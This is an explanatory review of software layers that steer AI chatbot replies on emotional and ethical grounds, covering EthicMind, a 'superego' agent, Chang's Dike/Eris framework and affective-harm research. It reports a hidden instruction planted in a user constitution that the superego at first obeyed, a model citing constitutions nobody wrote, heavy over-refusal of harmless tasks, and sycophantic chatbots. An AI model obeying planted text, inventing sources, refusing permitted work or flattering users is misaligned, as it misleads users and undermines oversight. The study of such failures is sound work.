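# Emotional-ethical layers between AI models and their users, and how they differ from aligning the model itself

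## What is an emotional-ethical layer, and why do people propose one?

An emotional-ethical layer is software that sits between a general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the person using it. It interprets the emotional and moral context of a conversation, and may then prompt the model to answer more gently, change the answer, hand the conversation to another model, or show the user a crisis line. It does not change the model itself. Engineers have long used the term "middleware" for programs that sit between two others and handle what passes between them, but "emotional-ethical middleware" is not an established technical term. People who build or propose these layers use names including firewalls, superegos, frameworks and harnesses.

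The evidence is scattered as a result. Some comes from tests that builders ran on their own research systems, which fit the description. Some comes from ChatGPT, where OpenAI has used something of this sort on a very large scale. Several designs exist only as posts on internet forums, with no real test behind them. An obvious alternative to the layer is to train the model itself to behave well, and much of the debate is about what each approach can do that the other can't.

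### One message, there and back

Suppose someone types "I lost my job and don't see the point any more" into a chat application. The application sends the message to a server, where a program combines it with the earlier turns of the conversation and puts a system prompt ahead of both. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company behind the application writes and the user normally never sees. The model receives the combined text and produces a reply, which the application shows to the user.

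A layer attaches to a general-purpose language model, called the underlying model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how it responds to any given text. The weights no longer change during ordinary use, which engineers call inference time, as opposed to training time. But the same weights can produce very different answers depending on the incoming text, so a layer can change the answers by changing that text.

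How much can the incoming text alone change? Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, measured it for moral dilemmas. They wrote a system prompt that makes a model reason in five steps: name a protagonist, list everyone with a stake in the outcome, project the consequences two steps ahead, state what is uncertain, and only then commit to an action. They tried it on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models from three companies. Without the prompt, up to 31% of the models' reasoning named at most one affected person; with it, under 1% did. Reasoning that admitted no uncertainty at all fell from as much as 72% to somewhere between 1% and 24%, depending on the model. No weight changed. (These figures count what the reasoning mentions. A model can list every stakeholder and still give bad advice.)

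A layer can intervene at several points between the user and the model. It usually has to analyze the conversation first, often with a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as "possible crisis" or "no concern". It can then do four things.

The layer can guide the model's answer by adding a note to the user's message before the model receives it, for example that the user may be in despair and that the reply should ask about this before offering any job-hunting tips. The model still writes the entire reply. *EthicMind* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that works this way and needs no additional training.

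An emotional-ethical layer can rewrite the model's answer before the user sees it. For example, the model might draft a cheerful list of ten ways to improve a CV, which the layer then checks and edits. Some designs split the checking among several components. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* describes a system modeled on the three branches of government, in which the model generates the answer, a second component sets the ethical rules, and a third interprets them in context.

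The layer can route a message, which means choosing a different model to answer it based on its content. That model might be slower, or its makers might have trained it more carefully for that kind of conversation.

The layer can also interrupt the conversation to show a crisis line or alert a person who can take over.

Each of these is an intervention, and one layer may use several. It also matters where the layer checks text. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, a 2025 paper by Nell Watson and colleagues on a "superego" agent, describes the trade-off. Screening incoming messages is quick and keeps harmful requests from reaching the model, but an overly strict screen frustrates people whose questions are complicated but innocent. Checking outgoing text gives the model room to work out what the user meant, but may catch problems late or miss them. Watson and colleagues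 expect the best design to combine a light screen on incoming messages with closer checks later in the process.

A single message may not be enough to judge a user's emotional state. The job-loss message could come from someone fed up with writing applications or from someone thinking of suicide. If the user then asks how high the local bridges are, a check of that message alone would classify it as a geography question and miss the possible suicide risk.

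The alternative to a layer is core alignment, which is training that changes a model's weights so that the model itself tends to act as intended. A model with good core alignment would answer the job-loss message with care even in an application with no layer or system prompt. A layer nearly always sits on top of a model that has already had some of this training.

### Older relatives

Software that responds to feelings is much older than chatbots. In *Affective Computing*, a report from the MIT Media Laboratory, Picard (1995) defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One of the report's scenarios is a computer piano teacher that follows the pupil's face as well as their playing. If the pupil makes many errors and looks frustrated, the teacher slows down and offers encouragement. If the pupil is doing well and enjoying it, the teacher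 sets harder exercises. But a pupil may also look distressed without playing any wrong notes. Picard lists a moving requiem, a stuck piano key, or a need to ask for more information as possible causes. The program needs some idea of the cause before it can act on the emotion, which is roughly the difficulty with the job-loss message.

The piano teacher was imaginary, but the MIT group went on to build working systems. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* reports one that responded to users' frustration and appeared to ease it. Picard (1999) also wrote in *Affective Computing for HCI*, "Not all computers need to pay attention to emotions," adding that some machines do perfectly well as rigid tools.

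The ethical half of the idea has a precedent in military robotics. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a component between the program that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. It checked each proposed lethal action against constraints from the laws of war and blocked any that broke one. Its output was close to a yes or no on whether to fire.

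Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* then moved the design from the battlefield to the clinic, and the result looks much like an emotional-ethical layer. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles. Caregivers misread the blank expression, which harms the relationship and the patient's dignity. Shim and Arkin wanted a robot that would sit in on the conversation and step in when that began to happen.

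They replaced the constraints with six if-then rules, each triggering its own kind of intervention, because "permit or forbid" was too coarse for this job. Four rules concern signs of anger or withdrawal in the patient (yelling, foul language, interrupting, long silence), one concerns a patient who leaves the seat before the session ends, and one concerns physical safety. To detect yelling, for example, the robot measures the patient's average loudness, α, in the first few minutes, then checks whether the voice stays above α + τ decibels for longer than a set time. The designers choose the margin τ by experiment. The interruption rule exempts small noises of agreement such as "uh-huh". Shim and Arkin acknowledge that these signals are crude. They left out subtler ones, such as a slight change in the nuance of a sentence, because software of the time could hardly detect them.

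In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes how the team then put the governor on a humanoid robot, filmed simulated interventions, and asked people aged 60 or over whether the robot had acted appropriately. Their opinions of a staged scene are useful for revising the rules, but they don't show whether the robot would protect anyone's dignity in a real session. The robot also mediated between two people, whereas the newer proposals involve a person and a machine.

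### The complaint that safety checks miss feelings

The reason that best fits the name "emotional-ethical" is a complaint that ordinary safety checks look only for forbidden content, such as weapons instructions or threats. Neither the job-loss message nor a question about bridges contains anything forbidden. Deng and colleagues argue more generally that safety research has concentrated on overt harms and neglected problems that develop gradually over a conversation.

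Lee DongHun, who posts as an "AI System Architect & Emotional Ethics Designer", takes the complaint further in *Emotion Firewall 1.0* (2025), arguing that modern interfaces manipulate emotion by default. In Lee's account, endless feeds are designed for arousal, recommendation systems detect a mood and reinforce it, and users often can't tell why they feel bad or why they clicked. Lee fears that users will lose their "emotional autonomy" and proposes three modules to protect it. The first logs changes in the user's emotions as they happen, the second suggests restorative content or a moment of reflection when those emotions drift, and the third flags manipulative patterns, such as overexposure to a stimulus, for the user to review.

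Most of this would show the user information without changing the model's answers, so it only loosely fits the list of four interventions. In a companion post, *A Framework to Protect Emotional Autonomy in AI Systems*, Lee argues that preserving people's emotional states is a foundation that comes before modelling behaviour, where most alignment work begins. Lee doesn't explain in these posts how the software would distinguish a healthy change of mood from a harmful one, which a layer that suggests "balance" would need to do. Lee calls the design a "philosophical blueprint" and mentions experiments with browser-based prototypes, but gives no test results.

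*Interpretive Layers and Relational Weighting*, a post by the developer of the ANGEL Project, argues that correcting a model's outputs is not enough, because deception and flattery arise from a failure to interpret what matters in a situation. The proposed layer gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score for emotional importance, adds up the scores over a conversation, and uses the totals to calm or escalate the system's responses. The post calls these scores "weights", but they are unrelated to the weights inside the model, and the layer sits outside those.

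ANGEL exists as a small Python simulation. According to its developer, the scores rose and fell with the system's escalating and calming responses and revealed hidden states such as stress or defensiveness. The post gives no figures, no comparison with a simpler method, and no explanation of how anyone checked that the hidden states were real. The claim that this mechanism would also reduce deception in a large model remains untested.

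### Developers who cannot touch the weights

People also propose these layers because a school, a clinic or a small software firm can add one without changing the model itself. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and everyone else who builds on those models has to use the weights as they are.

Josh H makes this case in *Userland Alignment*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The title borrows a term from operating systems such as Linux, where the kernel is the protected core and "userland" is everything that runs on top of it. By analogy, the kernel is the model's weights, which are expensive to develop and closed to outsiders. The userland is the harness, software that anyone can write to feed the model prompts and connect it to the outside world.

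Current models behave well inside some systems and badly inside others, so Josh H thinks it is a category mistake to call a model "aligned" or "misaligned" at all, and that we should judge the whole system instead. But models can still be compared across systems. If one model behaves well in 95 harnesses out of 100 and another in only 20, the difference lies in the models, and it seems natural to call the first better aligned. Josh H leaves room for this by referring to models' "tendencies", and presents work on harnesses as a complement to work on models, conceding that work on models may be the more important problem.

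Josh H's practical point holds either way. The leading companies have few places on their alignment teams, and outside experiments on training often cost too much, but trying out a harness is cheap. However, Josh H is worried about catastrophe from very powerful AI, doesn't discuss distressed users, and doesn't report that anyone has built or tested a harness. The post supports an emotional-ethical layer only by arguing that people outside those companies are in a position to build one.

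Watson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for engineering reasons. They considered training moral oversight into the model, which would let it do its task and reflect on it in one pass but would take a lot of data, computing power and specialist skill. They chose an external agent instead because it can attach to existing models without retraining. They accept that running several processes together adds overhead and that the overseer must be capable enough to see through disguised requests.

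### Values that belong to the user

Watson and colleagues propose a layer mainly so that users can choose their own rules. Companies train one model for everybody, and a single set of rules can't fit a vegan, an observant Jew and a primary-school teacher equally well. In their system, the user picks from a library of "Creed Constitutions", written sets of rules for a way of life or a setting, and gives each a strictness from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). The constitutions sit on a separate server, and any compatible program can fetch them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside data and tools, so in principle users can keep the same constitutions when they switch models. The researchers showed the connection working with Anthropic's Claude models.

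They designed the superego for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as talk. Between an agent that finds a product and an agent that buys it, for instance, the superego inspects the purchase. The procedure runs in a fixed order:

1. It compares the proposed action with a "universal ethical floor", a set of baseline rules that no user can switch off, and blocks any action that breaks one.
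2. It compares the action with the user's constitutions, at the strictness the user chose. If nothing conflicts, the action goes ahead.
3. If the action breaks a rule at the top level of strictness, the superego blocks it. If the rules are ambiguous or contradict each other, it asks the user.
4. For lesser conflicts, it proposes an alternative that fits the rules.

This is the only one of the four proposals with substantial test results. The researchers built a prototype and tested it on AgentHarm, a public collection of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 52.6% of the harmful tasks on its own and 99.4% with the superego. Gemini's average harm score fell by 98.3%, from 0.277 to 0.005. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 72% of the harmful tasks on its own and 100% with the superego.

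At first, adding the superego made both models refuse far more harmless tasks. Gemini's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 75%, and Claude's from 2.3% to 52.3%. After some early tuning, the researchers reviewed 19 of these refusals by hand and judged 11 appropriate (one supposedly harmless task looked like gift-card fraud), 3 debatable and 5 plainly wrong. They then clarified the superego's instructions in ordinary English, for example telling it to assume that people with access to an email account are allowed to use it. After two main revisions, Claude with the superego refused 2.27% of harmless tasks, the same as Claude alone, and 96.6% of harmful ones. They report that Gemini's refusal rate on harmless tasks fell only to about 50%.

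It is impressive that a few sentences of English could do this, and it supports the claim that layers are easy to adjust. But the 2.27% figure needs some caution, because the researchers revised the instructions after studying refusals on these same tasks, and they report no results on harmless tasks that weren't used in the revisions.

A larger gap here is that these tests concerned fraud, copying and other misuse, and none involved a person in distress. They also used only the universal floor. The user-chosen constitutions, which are the point of the design, had no benchmark test, and studies with users were still being planned. The researchers' findings on the constitutions are informal and mixed. When they loaded 28 at once to plan a picnic, the underlying model drew on only a few and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that nobody had written.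 In another trial, they hid an instruction inside a constitution, telling the superego to override requests on a certain topic and have the agent write a poem about trees. The superego complied at first and began to resist only after repeated attempts. This is a concern for the planned marketplace, where people would share and adapt each other's constitutions.

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) shares the goal but raises a more basic objection. Gwern wants every person to have an AI that holds that person's values and screens incoming messages for manipulation, but thinks that prompting a model with frozen weights can never achieve this. A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is too small for a lifetime of relevant material, and examples in a prompt mostly help a model locate something it has already learned. The model would have to keep updating its weights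 to learn from its one user, and ask that user for corrections along the way.

Gwern argues partly from years of failing to get chatbots to write like Gwern, and marks the essay's confidence as only "possible". The objection also seems stronger for some values than for others. A prompt can include a rule like "no pork", but it may not be able to convey a sense of when a friend wants advice and when they want company. A layer that has to answer the job-loss message needs something closer to that sense.

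## How does a layer read a message and plan the reply?

EthicMind has an ordinary language model describe the user's situation, then choose an approach, and only then write the reply. Each step is a separate call to the same model with a different prompt, so the layer is little more than three prompts and the code that passes text between them.

### From the overdose to the answer

Deng and colleagues illustrate the problem with COSMO-3B, a small chatbot trained to uphold social norms. A user who seems detached and morally torn tells it about witnessing an overdose. Its reply includes "It is wrong to keep quiet and let others suffer." Few people would dispute the rule, but someone who has watched a person overdose may be in shock, and a flat rebuke could end the conversation before the user has explained what happened.

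EthicMind starts from the dialogue history, D, which contains everything the user and the chatbot have written so far, ending with the user's latest message. It then takes three steps:

1. The analyzer, A, reads the history and returns a risk category c, a description of the user's emotion e, and a set of moral rules r. In symbols, (c, e, r) = A(D).
2. The planner, P, turns these into a strategy: s = P(D, c, e, r).
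3. The generator, G, writes the answer: a = G(D, s, c, e, r).

The answer is added to the conversation history, and the steps repeat when the user writes again. Like EthicMind, *STRIDE-ED* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts step-by-step reasoning and a choice of strategy before an empathetic reply.

The category c is one of six: serious illegal conduct, ethical violations (breaches of professional or social standards), moral dilemmas, social misconduct such as rudeness, potentially harmful behaviors such as heavy drinking, and benign conversation. The emotion e is free text of at most five words, because a fixed list of emotions could not describe someone who is "ashamed but defensive". There are up to three rules r, which the researchers call rules of thumb, and each is a judgment of at most 15 words about something in the conversation.

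For the overdose, a plausible analysis would be c = moral dilemma, e = "numb, perhaps guilty", and a rule such as "It is wrong to leave someone who has overdosed without help." That rule is very close to the sentence COSMO sent because the analyzer is prompted to write rules that express a clear judgment, with "It is wrong to..." as a suggested pattern. In EthicMind, however, the user never sees the rule. It goes to the generator along with the words "numb, perhaps guilty", and the generator is instructed to be warm, avoid sounding judgmental, and mention details from the user's latest message.

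On the first turn, the planner picks one of three ready-made strategies for the message's category. For a moral dilemma, the strategies are to offer a wider range of perspectives, list pros and cons, or ask questions that help the user work out what they value. A reply based on the questions might ask what has been going through the user's mind since the dilemma arose. On later turns, the planner writes its own strategy, using the ready-made ones as examples, so it can become firmer if the user dismisses the question.

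The reply depends heavily on c. If the analyzer had classified the overdose as serious illegal conduct, the options would have been a direct warning, the legal consequences, and a check that the user has understood. The reply would probably have been much closer to COSMO's.

The job-loss message shows a bigger problem with the categories, because none of them is for a person in distress. The message describes no crime, rudeness, conflict of values or bad habit, so the definitions make it benign conversation, for which the ready-made strategies are light topics, humor, or friendly curiosity. The analyzer might still write "hopeless" under e, and the generator would see it, but the plan would steer the reply toward one of those strategies. None of the 18 ready-made strategies refers the user to a crisis line or to another person. EthicMind was designed mostly with users in mind who describe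 doing something questionable.

The layer handles the follow-up question about bridges better because the analyzer's prompt instructs it to read the whole dialogue and watch for serious unresolved risks from earlier messages, even if the latest one looks harmless. This works only within one conversation, since EthicMind has no memory for following a person from day to day.

Deng and colleagues print a log of the layer responding to a less sympathetic user, who opens with a joke about a school shooting. The analyzer classifies the message as social misconduct, labels the emotion "mocking", and produces three rules against joking about tragedies. The strategy is "Light Correction", and the reply says that such jokes can hurt people and suggests a change of subject. The user answers that people killed by a shooter deserve ridicule. The category stays the same, the strategy becomes "Firm Correction",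 and the reply is sterner. The plan therefore adapts from one message to the next. But the analyzer labels the user's emotion in the second message "disturbingly dismissive", which is a judgment of the user and gives the generator very little information about what the user feels.

### What the test measured

Deng and colleagues took about 1,000 dialogues from a public collection in which users raise ethically awkward subjects. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sorted them into the six categories that EthicMind uses. After two of the researchers checked that the labels were reasonable, the team kept 298 dialogues, roughly 50 per category. They attached the layer to GPT-4o and to two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. For comparison, each model also answered without the layer, using a short standing instruction to be empathetic and not to justify harmful behavior.

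GPT-4o scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on respectful tone, ethical guidance, empathy, and how specific and engaging the replies were. Separately, three human annotators read each pair of conversations without knowing which system produced which, and chose the one they preferred.

| Underlying model | Score without the layer | Score with EthicMind | Annotators preferred EthicMind | Annotators preferred the model alone |
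|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.37 | 7.53 | 52.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.68 | 7.82 | 68.5% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 7.60 | 7.90 | 70.5% | 19.8% |

The human result for GPT-4o is the most convincing in the study. The gain was small, at 0.30 on a ten-point scale, but the annotators preferred the layered version in about 210 of the 298 pairs and the plain one in about 59, and the rest were ties. Agreement among the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.42 and 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

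GPT-4o may favor its own style when it scores its own replies. This matters less here because GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies in its own comparison, so any such bias should raise both scores. Deng and colleagues also repeated the scoring with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which gave lower scores throughout but a similar gain for GPT-4o, from 6.88 to 7.22.

A more serious limitation is that the user in these tests is a program, which rewords the original person's messages to fit the conversation so far while keeping their intent. In one test dialogue, the simulated user asks whether they can report an ex-stepdaughter to the police, explains that they are just tired of dealing with her, and then says they will report her anyway. The program sends that last message whether the chatbot has encouraged the report, refused to discuss it, or gently questioned the motive. The scores therefore measure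 the quality of the replies but not their effect on what a person does next, which is a large part of the reason for wanting better replies.

The same dialogue gives an idea of what the AI judge rewards. GPT-4o on its own answered the question, saying that anyone can make a report if they believe there has been a crime or there is a safety concern. With EthicMind, it never quite answered and instead asked whether frustration was behind the plan. The judge scored the EthicMind version higher, giving it 8 rather than 6 for empathy and 9 rather than 7 for specificity and engagement. All three layered replies open with "It sounds like", despite a warning against formulaic phrasing in the generator's prompt. The smaller Llama model, with the layer attached, opens its three replies with "I can sense", "I sense" and "I sense". A real user might find that irritating by the third message, but the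 judge also gave that conversation 8 for empathy.

Reply length may also affect the scores. Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model included for comparison, scored 7.24 for ethical guidance, higher than GPT-4o without EthicMind (6.83) and higher than EthicMind on both of the newer Llama models. Its replies averaged 118 tokens, about twice as long as most of the others. When Claude did the scoring, Llama 2 fell slightly behind GPT-4o, so the advantage depends on the judge. EthicMind's replies were 13% to 21% longer than those of the same models without it.

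The scores by category only partly support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the layer helps particularly in high-risk and morally ambiguous conversations. GPT-4o gained most in benign chat (7.35 to 7.74), narrowly ahead of moral dilemmas, and least in serious illegal conduct (7.71 to 7.85). Llama 3 8B did gain most in serious illegal conduct (6.94 to 7.51), but it barely improved on moral dilemmas (7.49 to 7.53).

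The small model's scores also fell in two categories, from 7.59 to 7.33 for benign chat and from 7.84 to 7.74 for potentially harmful habits. Llama 3.3 70B's score for harmful habits fell too, by a negligible 0.02, although the researchers write that it improved in every category. One possible explanation for the drop in benign chat is that the analyzer is prompted for moral rules regardless of the subject, and a weaker model may be worse at ignoring rules that the conversation doesn't need. If so, a layer on a weaker model could improve the rare difficult conversation but make ordinary ones slightly preachy.

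### Which step does the work?

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed the emotion analysis, the rules of thumb and the planner one at a time. They write that removing the planner caused the largest and most widespread losses, because the planner combines the other information into a single approach. The overall scores support this claim for only one of the three models, which weakens the case for planning as a separate step.

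| Underlying model | Gain from the whole layer | Loss without emotion analysis | Loss without rules | Loss without planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | **0.16** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | **0.14** | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | **0.22** | 0.12 | 0.12 |

For the two stronger models, reading the user's emotion mattered most. With GPT-4o, removing the planner did slightly less harm than removing any other part. In several cases, the losses from removing each part add up to more than the total gain, which suggests that the parts depend on one another.

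Removing the emotion analysis lowered GPT-4o's empathy score from 7.35 to 6.98, almost the same as with no layer (6.99). Removing the rules lowered its ethical guidance score from 7.31 to 6.82, almost the same as with no layer (6.83). The Llama models showed the same pattern, except that their scores fell somewhat below those with no layer. A model seems to write a more empathetic reply when it has just put the user's feelings into words, and to give more ethical guidance when it has just written down a moral rule.

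The two aims also conflict slightly. Removing the rules raised the larger Llama model's empathy score from 7.45 to 7.64 and the smaller one's from 7.31 to 7.46, though GPT-4o's score fell very slightly. The effect is small, but it reflects the same tension as the COSMO example, which EthicMind reduces but does not eliminate.

The layer adds computing. With GPT-4o, each turn used three model calls and about 1,571 tokens, compared with one call and about 205 tokens without the layer. Most of the extra tokens come from resending the conversation history with every call, since the replies are only slightly longer. Deng and colleagues suggest running the full sequence only for turns of medium or high risk. In this design the analyzer identifies those turns, so even a harmless message might need an extra call.

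None of the comparison systems used as much computation as the layer, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from dividing the work into analysis, planning and generation, and how much would come from any method that uses more computation. A fairer comparison would be a single call with a prompt that tells the model to consider the user's feelings and the ethics before replying, much like the five-step prompt that Cooper and Velásquez tried on moral dilemmas. Another would be to generate three replies and keep the best. The generator's prompt is also far more detailed than the plain models' short instruction, and the researchers tested no version with that prompt alone, so some of the 0.30 improvement could come from better prompting.

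The models tested are old by late 2026, and the study doesn't show whether newer ones would benefit more or less from the layer. Newer models commonly reason before they answer, which may already do part of the layer's work. Or they may follow the plan more faithfully and benefit more, as GPT-4o did compared with the small Llama.

### Measuring the emotion in a text

EthicMind uses one model in every role. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Chang, splits the roles among three branches. The language model only supplies knowledge. Dike, named after the Greek goddess of justice, sets the rules, and Eris, named after the goddess of discord, challenges Dike's decisions from other cultural viewpoints. Chang separates the roles partly because he is concerned that training a model to behave better can damage what it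 knows. Corrections from human moderators adjust Eris and never change the underlying model's weights.

The framework borrows an idea from psychology, that people who regulate their emotions also change their behavior. If hateful language comes from hate and fear, a program that turns down the hate and fear in a text should make the language more acceptable. To do that, it needs a way to measure them. Chang (2024), in *Behavioral Emotion Analysis Model for Large Language Models*, set out seven scales for the purpose, each with seven points from −1 to +1. Three of them are:

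| −1.0 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | Sadness | Pensiveness | Surprise | Serenity | Joy | Ecstasy |
| Terror | Fear | Apprehension | Calm | Boldness | Courage | Heroism |
| Rage | Anger | Annoyance | Tolerance | Composure | Peace | Tranquility |

The two ends of a scale are roughly opposites in language. Older psychological models paired anger with fear, but someone who is "not angry" isn't therefore afraid, so Chang pairs anger with peace. A program can then soften a text by moving along a scale, for example from rage to annoyance. Some placements are hard to defend (it isn't clear why surprise should be halfway between grief and ecstasy), though an administrator could adjust them.

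Chang leaves out guilt and shame because they usually follow an action instead of driving it, their triggers differ between cultures, and expressing them rarely violates an ethical code. Leaving them out may be reasonable for a program that moderates hostile posts, but it would be a serious gap in a layer for the person who witnessed the overdose, whose guilt could be the main thing a good reply has to address. EthicMind's free-text description could include that guilt.

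Early experiments showed that models can write to a setting on these scales. GPT-4 rewrote thirty poems by Keats and thirty by Emily Dickinson in a range of moods, and Google's Gemini rewrote the balcony scene from *Romeo and Juliet* with a disgusted Juliet. Dike has to do the reverse and work out the setting from the text. It learns to do so in four steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites each of a set of texts at several levels of some behavior. For love letters, Chang used seven levels: despair, longing, wishful, neutral, hopeful, contentment and joy.
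2. GPT-4 lists the main emotions in every rewritten version.
3. For each level, the program counts how often each emotion appeared. The counts form a profile of that level, written Γ.
4. To classify a new text, the program extracts its emotions and looks for the level whose profile is most similar.

An administrator then chooses a guardrail, the range of levels that the system will accept. If the levels are written as Ψ1 to Ψ7, a guardrail of [Ψ4, Ψ7] accepts everything from neutral to joy and flags anything sadder. Dike can block a flagged text or propose a version with the emotions adjusted.

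Why go through emotions at all, when GPT-4 could assign the level directly? Chang argues that models are better at recognizing other people's emotions than at classifying behavior, and that counting over many texts evens out individual mistakes. The profiles also turned out to be less tidy than GPT-4 expected. When Chang asked it which emotions go with each level, it matched sad levels with sad emotions and happy levels with happy ones. In the rewritten letters, despair often appeared alongside love and joy. A letter from Zelda Sayre to her future husband, F. Scott Fitzgerald, contains intense love, despair, happiness about their wedding plans, and anxiety. (All of the source texts were about love, however, so it would be odd if none of it survived in the despairing versions.)

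The training texts were 54 long letters and 12 well-known love poems. At seven levels each, the letters alone give 378 versions. Chang tested Dike on 24 other letters, using an average of the ratings from five university students, GPT-4 and Gemini as the correct answer. Dike's accuracy was 11.3 percentage points higher than that of GPT-4 classifying the letters directly, a difference of about three letters. The result is encouraging, but a different batch of letters could easily change it.

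Chang also sees it as an advantage that Dike spread its answers more evenly over the seven levels, whereas GPT-4 tended to choose the extremes. Entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread, was 2.13 for Dike, 1.80 for GPT-4 and 2.56 for the human raters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a useless program that picked levels at random would tend towards the maximum entropy for seven categories, log₂ 7 or about 2.81.

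Chang used love letters, although the framework is supposed to deal with harmful language, because commercial models refused to process the two collections of hate speech Chang had considered. The letters at least cover a wide emotional range, and Chang argues that a mechanism for moderating extreme positive emotions will work equally well on negative ones. The experiments don't test that claim. Hatred isn't simply the opposite of love, and a hostile writer may hide feelings that someone writing a love letter would express openly.

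### A debate with Eris

When Dike flags a text and suggests changes, Eris disputes them. Both components break the decision into subtopics and debate them in rounds. A setting called contentiousness controls how combative they are. It starts at 90%, and the program divides it by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals until it falls below 10%, so the exchange becomes more conciliatory over twelve rounds. If every statement takes one model call, a single disputed decision needs about 30 calls, including those for subtopics, openings and conclusions. If the two still disagree at the end, a human moderator decides, which happened in about 5% of cases in preliminary tests.

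The conference presentation for *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* gives the example of a user in France who writes that it is normal for men to greet friends and colleagues with a kiss on both cheeks. One component, Dike, flags this as inappropriate for promoting "non-heteronormative behavior". Another, Eris, explains that this is a standard French greeting, and the system approves the text with a note. The system reached the correct decision, but Dike's objection to men kissing hello shows a problem beyond unfamiliarity with French customs. The example would be more persuasive if Dike's original mistake had been more reasonable.

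In the main example of a rewrite, the original text says that immigrants are "flooding" into the country and "stealing jobs", and cites more than 500,000 illegal entries in a year. Dike detects fear, hate and pride and moves the text towards calm, acceptance and tolerance. The new version keeps the figure and says that immigration affects the job market in complex ways, with "challenges and opportunities for all residents". The presentation reports that the rewrite maintained 95% factual accuracy and reduced emotional toxicity by 87%, but does not explain how either was measured.

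The rewritten statement sounds calmer, but it also makes a different claim. The original writer believed that immigrants take jobs from citizens, and nothing in the original statement suggested that they bring opportunities. Editing a person's letter this way would change the opinion it expresses as well as its tone. The risk is smaller when a layer edits a chatbot's draft, because the draft isn't anybody's opinion, but a rewrite meant to adjust only the emotion could still remove a warning or an uncomfortable fact that the user needed.

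Chang gives examples and arguments for Eris but no scores. Chang reports that the debate reduces subjectivity and can handle words that are harmless within a group but offensive outside it. Chang describes the experiments on such words as preliminary, and does not count how many of Dike's errors Eris corrected or how many correct decisions it led Dike to change. Chang acknowledges that the framework still needs large-scale validation.

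### One model in every role, or several

EthicMind and Dike would treat the job-loss message very differently. EthicMind analyzes the user's message before any reply exists. Dike's check, as described, measures the emotional tone of a text that has already been written. If the underlying model drafted its cheerful list of ten ways to improve a CV, the draft would pass, because its tone is well inside a guardrail that runs from neutral to joy. The reply is bad because it doesn't match the user's mood, and a guardrail on the reply alone can't detect that. In earlier work, Chang envisages systems that respond to the user's emotional state, so a version of Dike could compare the message with the reply, but the tests didn't cover this.

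EthicMind has no step that checks the finished reply. If the generator doesn't follow the strategy, the user still receives what it wrote. The planner and generator also use the analyzer's category without checking it, so a wrong category can affect the reply. All three run on the same model, so whatever caused the misreading may well affect the planning and writing too. The best reason to add a component like Eris, which generates opposing arguments, is that it could catch some of these errors.

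Chang's design calls for separate components with their own architectures and weights. In the experiments, though, GPT-4 wrote the training versions and identified the emotions in them, so Dike inherits some of GPT-4's tendencies in interpreting emotion. A designer could test the value of independence fairly easily by running EthicMind's analyzer on a different company's model and counting how many misread messages it catches. There is modest evidence for having a model analyze the user before replying, but the case for a second, independent analysis rests mostly on a plausible argument and a few examples.

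## How does a layer follow a person over time and decide when to step in?

Someone who has lost a job might mention it to a chatbot on Monday, ask for help falling asleep on Wednesday, and a week later ask for an excuse to avoid seeing friends. A check of any one of these messages would find nothing wrong. To detect the pattern, a layer has to keep information from earlier messages, combine it with the latest one, and have a rule for when the combined information justifies stepping in. EthicMind keeps information only within a single conversation and has no such rule.

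### Harm that builds up

*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) defines affective harm as any effect of an AI system on someone's emotional life that lowers their wellbeing, undermines their emotional autonomy, weakens their ability to manage their own feelings, or makes them less able to act as themselves. It counts as harm even if the person doesn't recognize it.

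Ifländer and colleagues sort these harms by time scale. Single-turn harm comes from one bad output, such as a reply that encourages self-harm, and ordinary content checks cover most of it. Multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure, and each output may be acceptable on its own. Long-term harm changes what a person expects from other people or how they judge their own feelings, usually without their noticing. They regard these harms as different in kind, because a change in what someone expects of a friend is more than an accumulation of bad experiences.

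Ifländer and colleagues' main precedent involves recommendation algorithms, not chatbots. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died from an act of self-harm in 2017 after viewing large amounts of content about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. According to Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats*, a coroner ruled in 2022 that the content had contributed to her death and that the algorithms had pushed material she never asked for. Some of those posts would probably fail a check on their own, so a chatbot that always agrees is a clearer example of harm that builds over many messages. Suppose a user complains about their partner every evening and gets a sympathetic reply. No single reply is wrong, but after three months the user has read about ninety times that they are in the right. Ifländer and colleagues cite research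 in which agreeable chatbots left people surer of themselves and less willing to settle conflicts.

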